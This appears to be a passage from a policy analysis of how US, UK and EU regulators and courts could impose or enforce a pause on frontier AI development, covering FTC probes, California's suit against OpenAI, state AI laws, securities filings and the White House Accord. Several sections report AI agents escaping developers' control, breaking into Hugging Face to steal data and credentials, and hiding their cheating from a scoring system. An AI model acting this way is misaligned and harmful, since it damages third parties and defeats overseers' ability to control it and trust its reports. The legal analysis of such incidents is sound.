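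The FTC usually begins an investigation with a civil investigative demand, which is a subpoena for documents, written answers or testimony. A company that objects can force the FTC to go to court to enforce the demand. If the FTC finds a violation, it can seek an injunction, but only against a company that is breaking the law or about to. In 2019 an appeals court threw out a case against a drug maker, Shire ViroPharma, because the conduct had ended years earlier. OpenAI would argue it has already closed the gaps in its controls, and the FTC would respond by citing what happened in September.

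Most cases end in a consent order, in which the company accepts conditions, often for 20 years, without admitting fault. A first violation of Section 5 usually brings no fine, but breaking a consent order does. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking one.

Some of these orders have stopped companies from using AI. In 2021 the FTC made a photo app called Everalbum delete the face recognition models it had built from users' pictures, and in 2023 it banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. So the FTC can agree on a halt with a company it believes has broken the law, but any order would need precise terms. In 2018 an appeals court cancelled an order telling LabMD, a medical laboratory, to maintain "reasonable" security, because no judge could tell what obeying it required. An order to train models safely would have the same defect.

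### The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

The New York Post revealed on 30 September that the FTC was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, and the agency confirmed the investigation. The news came a day after AI executives signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. The FTC had taken its first steps before OpenAI disclosed the July incident, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*.

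On 14 October the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that each ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The FTC also planned to make top executives testify and to send demands to outside AI organisations. Unlike Anthropic's embedded evaluators, FTC staff do not need a company's invitation to investigate, and the agency can sue over what they find.

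A senior FTC official told the New York Post that the agency was not telling the companies to stop developing AI. The official said the United States had to win the race to superintelligence and that nothing in the investigation should stand in the way. These remarks described policy, not the limits of the law, so a later commission could take a different view.

Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, seems to have fairly conventional cases in mind. In August he said his AI cases were about marketing that promises more than the product delivers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). He also dislikes talking about AI systems as if they were people. In September he said that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. The analogy is imperfect, since nobody told OpenAI's agents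 to attack Hugging Face, but it suggests that he would hold the company responsible.

*FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that, as of 1 October, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation. An earlier legal memo, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, counts the FTC's consumer protection authority among the more promising existing powers over frontier AI, and concludes that a full system for tracking and licensing such models would almost certainly need new legislation.

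### Why product safety law fits badly

The Consumer Product Safety Commission can order recalls, ask a court to seize an imminently hazardous product, and ban a type of product when no safety standard would protect the public. Such a ban covers every manufacturer, including those that have done nothing wrong, and in that respect it resembles a pause more closely than anything the FTC can do.

But the commission's power covers "consumer products", which its 1972 statute defines as articles produced or distributed for consumers to use at home, at school, in recreation and so on. An article is ordinarily a physical thing. The commission can act against a heater or toy if the software inside makes it dangerous, but a chatbot on a company's servers is much harder to call an article. The research model behind most of the July attack is harder still, because OpenAI never meant to distribute it.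 The statute also covers death, injury and illness, while the agents in July stole data and credentials.

State courts can award damages for defective products under a different body of law, product liability, where the meaning of "product" is less settled. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim proceed against Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, to the extent that it concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. Florida's attorney general used the same theory against OpenAI in June 2026. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* lists ten counts, including two for product liability, and Altman is personally a defendant. If the state wins, OpenAI will have a financial reason to release models more carefully, but the theory would have less effect on models the company never releases.

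### California's case against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the testing itself in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. Three months earlier, the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) had announced a subpoena over the same incident.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims by Bonta. The first is under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its development work and let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. He says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

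The second claim is public nuisance, a doctrine against conduct that unreasonably interferes with the rights of a whole community. Lawyers first used it against blocked roads and foul smells, and states have since used it against entire industries, with mixed results. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld an order making former lead paint manufacturers pay to clean up old houses. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to apply the doctrine to opioid sales. California would have to show that the risk to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of testing models this way.

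The state wants injunctions, restitution, any profits OpenAI made from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, each defendant would owe about $200,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. But courts can count far more violations than that. In 2022 an appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson by treating each misleading brochure or sales contact about a surgical implant as a separate violation.

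The injunction matters more for a pause. California wants OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). A judge could word the order so that it temporarily halts some development, for instance by forbidding OpenAI to give its strongest models tools in training until an expert has checked the network. The Unfair Competition Law lets a court make whatever orders are necessary to prevent unfair competition. The order could cover data centres in other states because it would bind the company.

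California judges have issued disruptive orders of this sort before. In 2020 the state and three cities sued Uber and Lyft under the same law, among others, and a judge ordered the companies to stop treating their drivers as independent contractors. Both said they would have to suspend service in California. An appeals court put the order on hold and then upheld it, but voters changed the law before the order took effect.

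A ban on all frontier training would be much harder to defend. California's evidence concerns badly isolated models with access to tools, and much training involves neither. Once OpenAI had fixed the problem, the halt would lose its legal basis, even if the company's next model were far more dangerous than the last. In California, an appeal generally suspends an order to do something new but not an order not to do something, so OpenAI could delay building the monitors more easily than it could resume a forbidden training run.

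No court had ruled on any of this when the suit was reported. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major laboratory has identified, as quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. That is not much of a legal defence, since other companies' conduct would not excuse a violation by OpenAI. But it is a fair comment on using lawsuits to slow an industry, because a court order against OpenAI would leave Anthropic, Google and Meta free to continue.

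Bonta also has leverage over OpenAI through an earlier agreement. When he cleared the company's corporate restructuring in 2025, he signed a binding agreement that requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Delaware's attorney general, who also reviewed the restructuring, said the committee could halt a release. But that power belongs to the committee rather than to Bonta, and Anthropic and Google have no such agreement.

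### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

Neither of California's claims relies on the state's frontier AI law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to the California law, and the table describes the amended version.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
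|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same |
| Developers with the main duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Core duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
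| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who can sue | Attorney general | Attorney general |

SB 53 requires a developer's framework to explain how the developer assesses and limits catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The developer must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses only internally. The law protects employees who report dangers.

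Neither state can use its statute to forbid a training run or a release. New York's legislature originally voted to ban the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law has no such ban.

SB 53 could still turn a company's promise to pause into a legal duty. If a developer commits in its framework to stopping training at some level of danger, continuing to train would violate the statute, and Bonta would not need to show that any consumer had relied on the promise. But the developer writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

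The July incident exposes a gap in SB 53's reporting duty. Most of the incidents the law covers involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialized. One broader category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must show a materially greater catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating from the scoring system, but METR and Redwood found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. A lawyer could argue either way about whether OpenAI had to report the break-in.

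The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and directed the FTC to explain when federal law overrides them. On 1 July 2026, the FTC published a proposal that singled out Colorado's AI law for requiring companies to change their systems' answers (Mint, *‘Everyone should be deeply suspicious’*, 2026). That objection barely applies to SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which are mostly about disclosure, and does not affect general laws such as public nuisance.

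An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Congress can override state statutes, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. No general override appeared to have become law by early December 2026.

### Whether parallel consent orders could amount to a pause

In these cases officials have to show that a particular company misled people, caused harm, or created an unreasonable risk of harm. A coordinated pause is a precaution that applies to careful and careless developers alike, possibly before anything has gone wrong. Unfairness and nuisance also cover harm that is only likely, but each company's own conduct still has to justify the order against it.

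Several FTC orders issued at once might come closer to a coordinated pause. In 2012 the FTC settled on the same day with seven rent-to-own companies and a software maker, all accused of spying on customers through rented computers. It could try the same with the frontier developers that have lost control of agents. Each would promise not to train its strongest models with tools until an outside assessor had approved the safeguards, and to stop such training again after a serious failure. This arrangement would be much like the shared auditor in Alaga and Schuett's scheme, with fines for breaking the promises and a public authority to enforce them.

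The six-month halt in the example would be harder to obtain this way. An FTC order can cover somewhat more than the conduct that prompted it, but it must be reasonably related to that conduct, and a limit on training compute has little to do with a misleading safety claim. The fifth developer could refuse to settle, and if it had broken no law, the FTC would have no case against it. The Chinese company would be hard to reach unless it had assets or customers in the United States. An order also depends on the FTC's willingness to keep enforcing it. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled a year-old order against Rytr, an AI writing service, because it thought the order burdened innovation.

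Separate settlements would reduce the antitrust problem, since each company would be obeying an order, but might not remove it. The Supreme Court noted in *Broadcast Music v. CBS* (1979) that a consent judgment does not protect a company from antitrust claims by people who were not party to it. If the developers agreed on the terms among themselves and then took them to the FTC, subscribers could sue over that agreement.

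The tobacco settlement of 1998 offers the states a more ambitious model. The four largest US cigarette makers settled jointly with 46 states, accepting marketing limits and large annual payments that raised prices across the industry. When a wholesaler brought an antitrust suit, a federal appeals court ruled in 2001 that the *Noerr* doctrine protected the companies, because negotiating a settlement with the states counted as petitioning the government. The states also passed laws requiring manufacturers that stayed out of the settlement to pay into escrow for each cigarette sold, so that refusing to join would not give them a price advantage.

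State attorneys general could try to reach a settlement with AI developers like the one they reached with tobacco companies, and they already have several suits against OpenAI to bargain with. They would also need evidence against the other developers, and new state laws to put pressure on any company that refused to join. The tobacco settlement came more than four years after Mississippi filed the first state lawsuit.

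## Anthropic's securities filings and the reach of financial regulators

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share sales in the United States, can demand facts about a company's plans and finances once the company offers shares to the public, as Anthropic did in 2026. The SEC does not need to suspect the company of anything, whereas a state needs evidence of wrongdoing before it can bargain for a settlement like the tobacco one.

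### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic sent the SEC a confidential draft of its registration statement, Form S-1, on 1 June and published the statement on 26 October. A week later it added its third-quarter results, which Rijo (2026) details in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Revenue was $16.96 billion, up from $1.38 billion a year earlier. The company had an operating loss of $567 million, after a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter. It mainly blamed $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations.

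Anthropic had also signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. The total had reached $900.9 billion when the company began marketing the shares, and $451.6 billion of that was due before the end of 2030, according to dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Sets IPO Price Range At $70-$78 Per Share; Launches Roadshow* (2026).

The SEC declared Anthropic's registration effective on 18 November, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Prices IPO at $83 Ahead of Nasdaq Debut* (2026). Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026) reports that the offering raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share and valued the company at around $1.5 trillion. Trading was due to begin on Nasdaq on 19 November, and the sale to close the next day.

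In its filings, Anthropic treats slowing down mostly as a business risk. It warned that its precautions "could slow our capability gains" compared with less cautious rivals, as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. It also warned that a safety incident at any frontier developer could bring "sweeping regulatory responses", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. In the November amendment, Anthropic said it might "imminently" reach the point that its safety policy calls "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* concludes from the October filing that the company will accept embedded evaluators but will not otherwise pace itself unless the whole industry does.

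### What a six-month halt would cost

Customers pay Anthropic largely based on usage, while many of its computing costs are fixed. Slower growth could therefore strain its cash and raise the risk of default, a danger included in the filing, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

Anthropic could nevertheless afford the halt in the running example. It held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and about $70 billion of its commitments fell due within 12 months, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). If those payments are spread evenly, six months of them would total roughly $35 billion, and the company would still be selling its existing models. It had rented the expensive extra computing power because it couldn't meet customer demand. Chips freed from training could meet some of that demand,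 so a halt might even improve the company's finances at first.

The damage would come later. Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. Unless Anthropic had finished training a model before the halt, it might have nothing that new to sell by the end, while the fifth developer would have kept improving its own models. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises boards to model a 90-day delay (half the length of the halt in the example) before approving any launch, including its effect on computing bills, customer contracts and executives' pay.

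### Why the SEC does not judge the plan

The Securities Act of 1933 bars a company from selling shares to the public until its registration statement takes effect. SEC staff first read drafts of the statement and send comments. They may ask the company to explain its accounting, support its claims or say more about risks, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026).

In The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a lawyer compared Anthropic's draft filings and found that a claim about "the fastest enterprise adoption of any technology in history" had disappeared. He attributes this to the SEC's staff, though their letters were not yet public. If he is right, the review changed how Anthropic described its business but not the business itself.

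The SEC can refuse to let a registration take effect, or suspend it with a stop order, if the document is false or incomplete in an important respect, but not because the business is dangerous or the shares are a bad investment. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the SEC has neither approved nor disapproved the shares, and that it is a crime to claim otherwise.

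Some US states used to go further and block share offerings they considered too risky. In 1980, Massachusetts kept its residents from buying into Apple's first share offering for this reason. Congress took that power away in 1996 for shares listed on the main national exchanges. An official who thinks frontier training is reckless, or that a pause is foolish, therefore cannot impose that view as a condition of the sale.

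### When a pause would become public

A company has to disclose many kinds of "material" fact. The Supreme Court defined a material fact in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) as one that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Under *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), courts weigh the probability of an event that may never happen against its size. *Basic* concerned merger talks that a company had falsely denied, and talks about a pause would raise the same problem. A company can usually stay silent about such talks, but it must not deny them.

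| Event in the six-month halt | What a US-listed member would normally disclose |
|---|---|
| Talks begin | Nothing yet, if its other statements remain accurate |
| The companies sign a contract | The contract's main terms within four business days, on a Form 8-K, if it is material and outside ordinary business |
| A quarter ends | Known effects on revenue, costs and risks, in the quarterly report |
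| A rumour of secret training moves the share price | Possibly a clarification, if Nasdaq asks for one |
| The company ends the contract early | The termination, within four business days, if it is material |

A signed promise to start no large training run for six months would almost certainly be material to Anthropic's investors. Alphabet, Google's parent, could argue that the same promise matters less to a company that earns most of its money from advertising. OpenAI doesn't file securities reports because it has not listed its shares, and Yeni Şafak reports that it plans to wait until 2027 to list them. In the voluntary version of Alaga and Schuett's pausing scheme, developers sign no contract, so a pause might first appear in a quarterly report.

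Disclosure would help the subscribers suing in California, because they would no longer need to infer an agreement from three approving posts. Companies may redact minor commercial terms from a contract they file, but they could hardly redact the halt.

### What happens if the statements are false

People who bought shares in the offering can sue under Section 11 of the 1933 Act if the registration statement contained a material falsehood or left out a necessary material fact. They do not have to prove that Anthropic meant to mislead them. Directors and the banks that sold the shares are liable too, unless they investigated with reasonable care. Damages cannot exceed the offering price, roughly $81 billion in total.

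Anthropic's postponed pretraining run shows how such a claim could arise. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November, 12 days after the company priced its shares. It is unclear when Anthropic decided to postpone the run. If it decided before the sale and did not disclose it, buyers could argue that the prospectus was incomplete. Anthropic could reply that a delay of some weeks is immaterial to a company with $17 billion in quarterly revenue.

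People who buy shares later usually have to rely on Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general ban on fraud, and prove that the company acted deliberately or recklessly. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), investors complained that a company had not warned them about a United Nations limit on sulphur in shipping fuel, which threatened its oil storage business. The Supreme Court held that a company violates the rule's ban on misleading statements by telling a half-truth, but not by silence alone.

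A risk warning can mislead investors if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet because its reports had said privacy failures might happen, after Google had already found one in its social network. If Anthropic joined a pause and kept telling investors that safety measures "could" slow its progress, it would invite the same claim.

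These rules would also give some legal force to a public promise to pause. If a listed company announced a halt and then trained in secret, the SEC could subpoena its records, fine it and ask a court to bar its executives from running public companies. But the offence would be deceiving investors, so the company could correct its statement and lawfully carry on training.

### What directors owe shareholders

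Directors of an ordinary US corporation have wide freedom to turn down revenue. In 1968 an Illinois court rejected a suit by a shareholder of the Chicago Cubs baseball team, whose president refused to install floodlights for profitable night games. The court would not second-guess the decision without signs of fraud, illegality or a conflict of interest. Alphabet's directors could defend a pause in the same way, by arguing that a serious accident would cost the company more than a delay, but they could not safely say they were sacrificing shareholders' interests for humanity's. In 2010 a Delaware judge rejected a similar defence from the founders of Craigslist, the classified advertising site.

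Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. A court will accept the balance they strike if they were informed, had no personal stake and reached a decision that some person of sound judgment would approve. In a listed company, shareholders can sue over that balance only if they own 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offering price, $2 million buys about 24,000 Anthropic shares. Members of the public cannot sue over it. The law therefore makes it easier for Anthropic to pause but does little to compel it to.

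Neither kind of corporation protects directors who knowingly approve an illegal act, even a well-meant one. Directors asked to approve a pause agreement would want antitrust advice before signing.

Ordinary investors would also struggle to remove directors who chose to pause. Anthropic's seven founders share a block of stock with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake, elects most of the board. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) criticizes the arrangement for leaving public shareholders with "zero voice". On Zvi's reading of the filing, the trust is not an independent check because founders and employees together can overrule it. According to Sharma, an outside investor must have held at least 10 percent of a defined class of votes for a year to enforce the trust agreement.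 Under Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and one other officer normally decide whether a model's risks are acceptable.

### Why the US stability council cannot designate an AI company

The SEC protects investors. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators chaired by the treasury secretary, to watch for dangers to the financial system as a whole.

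The council's strongest power is to place a company that is not a bank under the supervision of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Two-thirds of the council's voting members, including the treasury secretary, must find that the company's distress or activities could threaten US financial stability. If a supervised company later poses a "grave threat" to that stability, the Federal Reserve can, on paper, order it to end an activity before a failure occurs, provided the council approves.

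But the council can designate only companies "predominantly engaged in financial activities", meaning finance accounts for at least 85 percent of their revenue or assets. It designated the insurer AIG and the lender GE Capital, among others. Anthropic gets substantially all its revenue from AI. It could fall outside the definition however large its debts were, because the definition depends on a company's activities rather than on how many others its failure would hurt.

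The council can still recommend that bank regulators set stricter standards for lending to AI companies. Those regulators may decline if they explain why.

### What UK and EU supervisors can order a technology supplier to do

Britain and the EU have laws that reach companies outside finance, because a bank can fail when its software supplier does.

In the United Kingdom, the Treasury can designate a supplier to financial firms as a "critical third party" if disruption to the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority can then make rules for the supplier, demand information, commission independent reports and direct it to do or not do something. If the supplier breaks the rules, they can restrict its sales to financial firms. The regime began in January 2025, and a year later a parliamentary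 committee complained that the Treasury had not designated any suppliers. It is unclear whether the Treasury has since designated an AI developer.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied since January 2025. In November 2025 European supervisors designated the first 19 critical suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. Supervisors can inspect these companies and impose daily penalties for withholding information. They can also recommend safety measures, which a supplier may refuse if it gives reasons. National authorities can then, as a last resort, order banks to suspend their use of the service or end the contract.

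If Anthropic were designated, an inspector could ask whether a new version of Claude might leak customers' data or fail during a market panic. Either risk could be grounds for keeping that version out of banks. Ordering Anthropic to stop training a model that no bank uses would be much harder to justify.

These laws exist mainly to keep services running, which could lead supervisors to oppose some kinds of pause. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June, every customer lost it the same evening. A supervisor would want notice, a substitute and continued security fixes. The six-month halt would meet those demands fairly easily because it leaves existing models on sale. Alaga and Schuett's scheme might not, because it restricts models already in use that resemble the one that failed.

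### Whether financial regulators could start or stop a pause

AI companies' borrowing gives central banks a more direct reason to care, and the Bank of England has warned about the risks of debt-funded AI investment. According to Yeni Şafak, the International Monetary Fund fears a "triple whammy" if AI proves less profitable than expected: share prices would fall, debts would become harder to repay, and suppliers would not receive revenue they had counted on.

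Several of Anthropic's suppliers are also its investors. Google, Broadcom, Nvidia and four other technology companies agreed to buy $26 billion of its stock alongside the public sale, dpa-AFX reports. Anthropic owes Google and Broadcom well over $200 billion for computing. A pause that made investors doubt Anthropic would make those payments could also lower the value of Anthropic's suppliers and lenders.

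Regulators could try to use this dependence on borrowed money to force a slowdown by making banks hold more capital against loans to AI companies, which would make the loans more expensive. US regulators tried something similar in 2013, when they issued guidance discouraging banks from lending to companies already deep in debt. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York later found that some of the lending had moved to lenders the guidance did not cover. AI companies also raise money from bond and share investors, who are not subject to bank rules. More expensive credit might delay data centres, but it would hurt weaker borrowers most, and Anthropic has enough cash for many months of training.

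Financial regulators have even less power to end a pause. None of the rules described here lets them order a company to resume training because its share price has fallen. The SEC can suspend trading in a company's shares for up to ten business days, which would give investors time to absorb the news but would not affect the pause.

The Bank of England could be more useful before a pause, by adding a six-month halt by the leading AI developers to the imagined crises it regularly tests British banks against. Banks that did badly would have to hold more capital or reduce their exposure. A government considering a compulsory pause would then know whether the pause risked a banking crisis, and could prepare for one.

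## The White House Accord and federal oversight without statutory power

Financial regulators cannot order AI developers to stop training. By early October 2026, President Trump had ruled out federal AI regulation, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*. His administration therefore oversaw frontier developers mainly through voluntary arrangements.

### Testing by agreement

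The government's main civilian tester of frontier models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its latest name, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, reflects the administration's decision to call AI "super intelligence".

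CAISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer hands it over. According to the nonprofit SSTI, the Commerce Department told CAISI to establish "voluntary agreements" with developers when it reorganised the centre in 2025. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic, which already had agreements, renegotiated theirs.

By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers can see what the underlying model can do. A company might be less willing to supply such versions to an agency that could punish it.

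CAISI cannot demand a model, delay a release or stop a training run. It also lacked permanent legal standing as of May, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. This leaves it exposed to politics. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, was its director for four days before the administration forced Burns out. White House officials reportedly disliked Burns's ties to Anthropic.

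### The June executive order

The White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), the executive order of 2 June, added a separate scheme for models that are unusually good at hacking. It gave officials 60 days to design a process with these steps:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
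2. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
3. The government and the developer choose together which partners get early access.

This order imposes duties only on officials. A developer can decline to take part without breaking any rule, and one that takes part can release its model whatever the testers find. The 30 days also come at the end of development, when the company already has a trained model that it can use in-house.

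The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. This is weaker than a ban on licensing, because the order also leaves agencies' existing powers intact. Ten days later, the commerce secretary used one of those powers, export control, against Anthropic.

*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials met their 1 August deadline, but that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

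### The Accord and its deadlines

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Nobody can enforce the one-page document in court, though Trump called it "morally binding" (quoted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

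The Accord covers training as well as deployment, which the June order barely addresses. It calls for four layers of control at each company. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates the White House announced for them on 3 December.

| Layer | What each company promised | Date | What the Accord leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models for dangerous abilities and keep them from hacking | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | Which results should stop a training run |
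| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix problems | 31 December 2026 | Whether the team can overrule managers |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess the controls independently | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | Who qualifies, and whether anyone publishes the findings |
| Board committee | Oversee the controls and receive reports | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 | What happens if the company has not complied |

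Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. Each company therefore chooses its own auditor, who reports to that company's board. In Alaga and Schuett's shared-auditor version of a pause, rivals learn of a failed test and stop too, but under the Accord they might never learn of the failure.

Anthropic planned to begin pretraining its next model in January, so it should have an auditor by then if it keeps to the schedule. But the Accord does not require the auditor's approval before training starts.

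The White House announced no penalty for missing a deadline, though other laws could impose one in some cases. If a company falsely claimed to have hired an independent auditor, the FTC might treat the claim as deception, and a listed company could also face a securities fraud case. A company could avoid both by openly withdrawing from the Accord.

### The task force and advice on when to stop training

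On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former SEC chairman. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They have 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due around 1 February 2027, a day after the last Accord deadline.

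Trump's announcement gave the group no power over companies and no role in enforcing the Accord. Ferguson can already investigate developers, but he would do so through the FTC. Kupor said on 12 October that the government would not "just sit around" waiting for companies to report that they had done their work, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He suggested that officials could verify what outside auditors find. He also argued against a broad slowdown, saying that adversaries would keep going.

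The government's most specific advice on stopping came on 16 October, when NIST, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* says the practices concern incidents in which an agent takes significant actions nobody told it to take and gets past its operator's controls. Under the practices, companies should assess the risks before each training run, and start or resume it only when their leadership is satisfied with the assessment.

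Each developer decides for itself when it is safe to resume, as in the voluntary version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme. OpenAI's leaders presumably thought their controls were good enough when they restarted training after the July incident, but another model got onto the internet in September.

### What the Justice Department will and will not do

The Justice Department issued a memo on corporate use of AI on 3 December, the same day as the Accord deadlines. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the department will not be a "general regulator" of AI development or deployment. The memo creates no new legal obligations, and Congress has not given the department the power to license models.

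The memo describes how prosecutors will decide whether to charge a company after something has gone wrong. They will ask what the company's AI had permission to do, how the company tracked risks, and how its managers responded to incidents. A serious compliance programme can count in a company's favour even if it failed to prevent the misconduct, but instructing an AI system to follow the law is not enough to show that a programme works. Because the memo draws on the Accord, prosecutors could be less sympathetic to a company that ignored its promises under the Accord, which is the closest the Accord comes to a federal sanction.

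That sanction matters only if somebody may have committed a crime. According to the memo, unplanned AI behaviour does not create criminal liability by itself, and prosecutors will look for wilful participation or wilful blindness. OpenAI did not plan the July attack, so prosecutors would need evidence that managers knew of the danger and deliberately ignored it. Basu mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months earlier. Much would depend on how specific those warnings were.

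In September, Trump claimed criminal power over AI companies. As the Justice Department describes it, this power allows the government to punish a reckless developer after the fact, but not to slow down a careful one.

The department also announced its own AI task force on 5 November. Prosecutors may have to notify it before opening an AI investigation or seeking charges, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Political appointees would therefore probably hear early about any case against a frontier developer.

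### Flexible oversight and unaccountable oversight

The main argument for voluntary oversight is speed. Less than three months after OpenAI discovered the July break-in, three agencies had published advice on preventing another, and they can revise it without asking Congress. A statute might set a threshold, such as an amount of training compute, that becomes outdated within a few years. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, considers it deeply flawed to require approval for such a fast-moving technology, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does for drugs.

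Yet Cato is also among the harshest critics of what the White House did instead. It calls the result "a licensing system in disguise", because officials can punish a company through export controls without publishing a standard, giving reasons or offering an appeal. The FDA must at least decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks. Cato predicts that companies that refuse the supposedly voluntary tests will face retaliation.

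The Fable 5 case does not quite support that prediction. Cato reports that, by Anthropic's account, the company had worked with officials to test the model and had been assured it was safe. Commerce restricted the model anyway. The case is better evidence that taking the tests does not protect a company, which gives developers less reason to take them.

Officials can also use their discretion to weaken safeguards. In March the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to relax its limits on autonomous weapons, Tom's Hardware reports. A federal judge later called the move "Orwellian". A safety pause that depended on the goodwill of the same officials would be fragile, and a new president could cancel the executive order on their first day in office.

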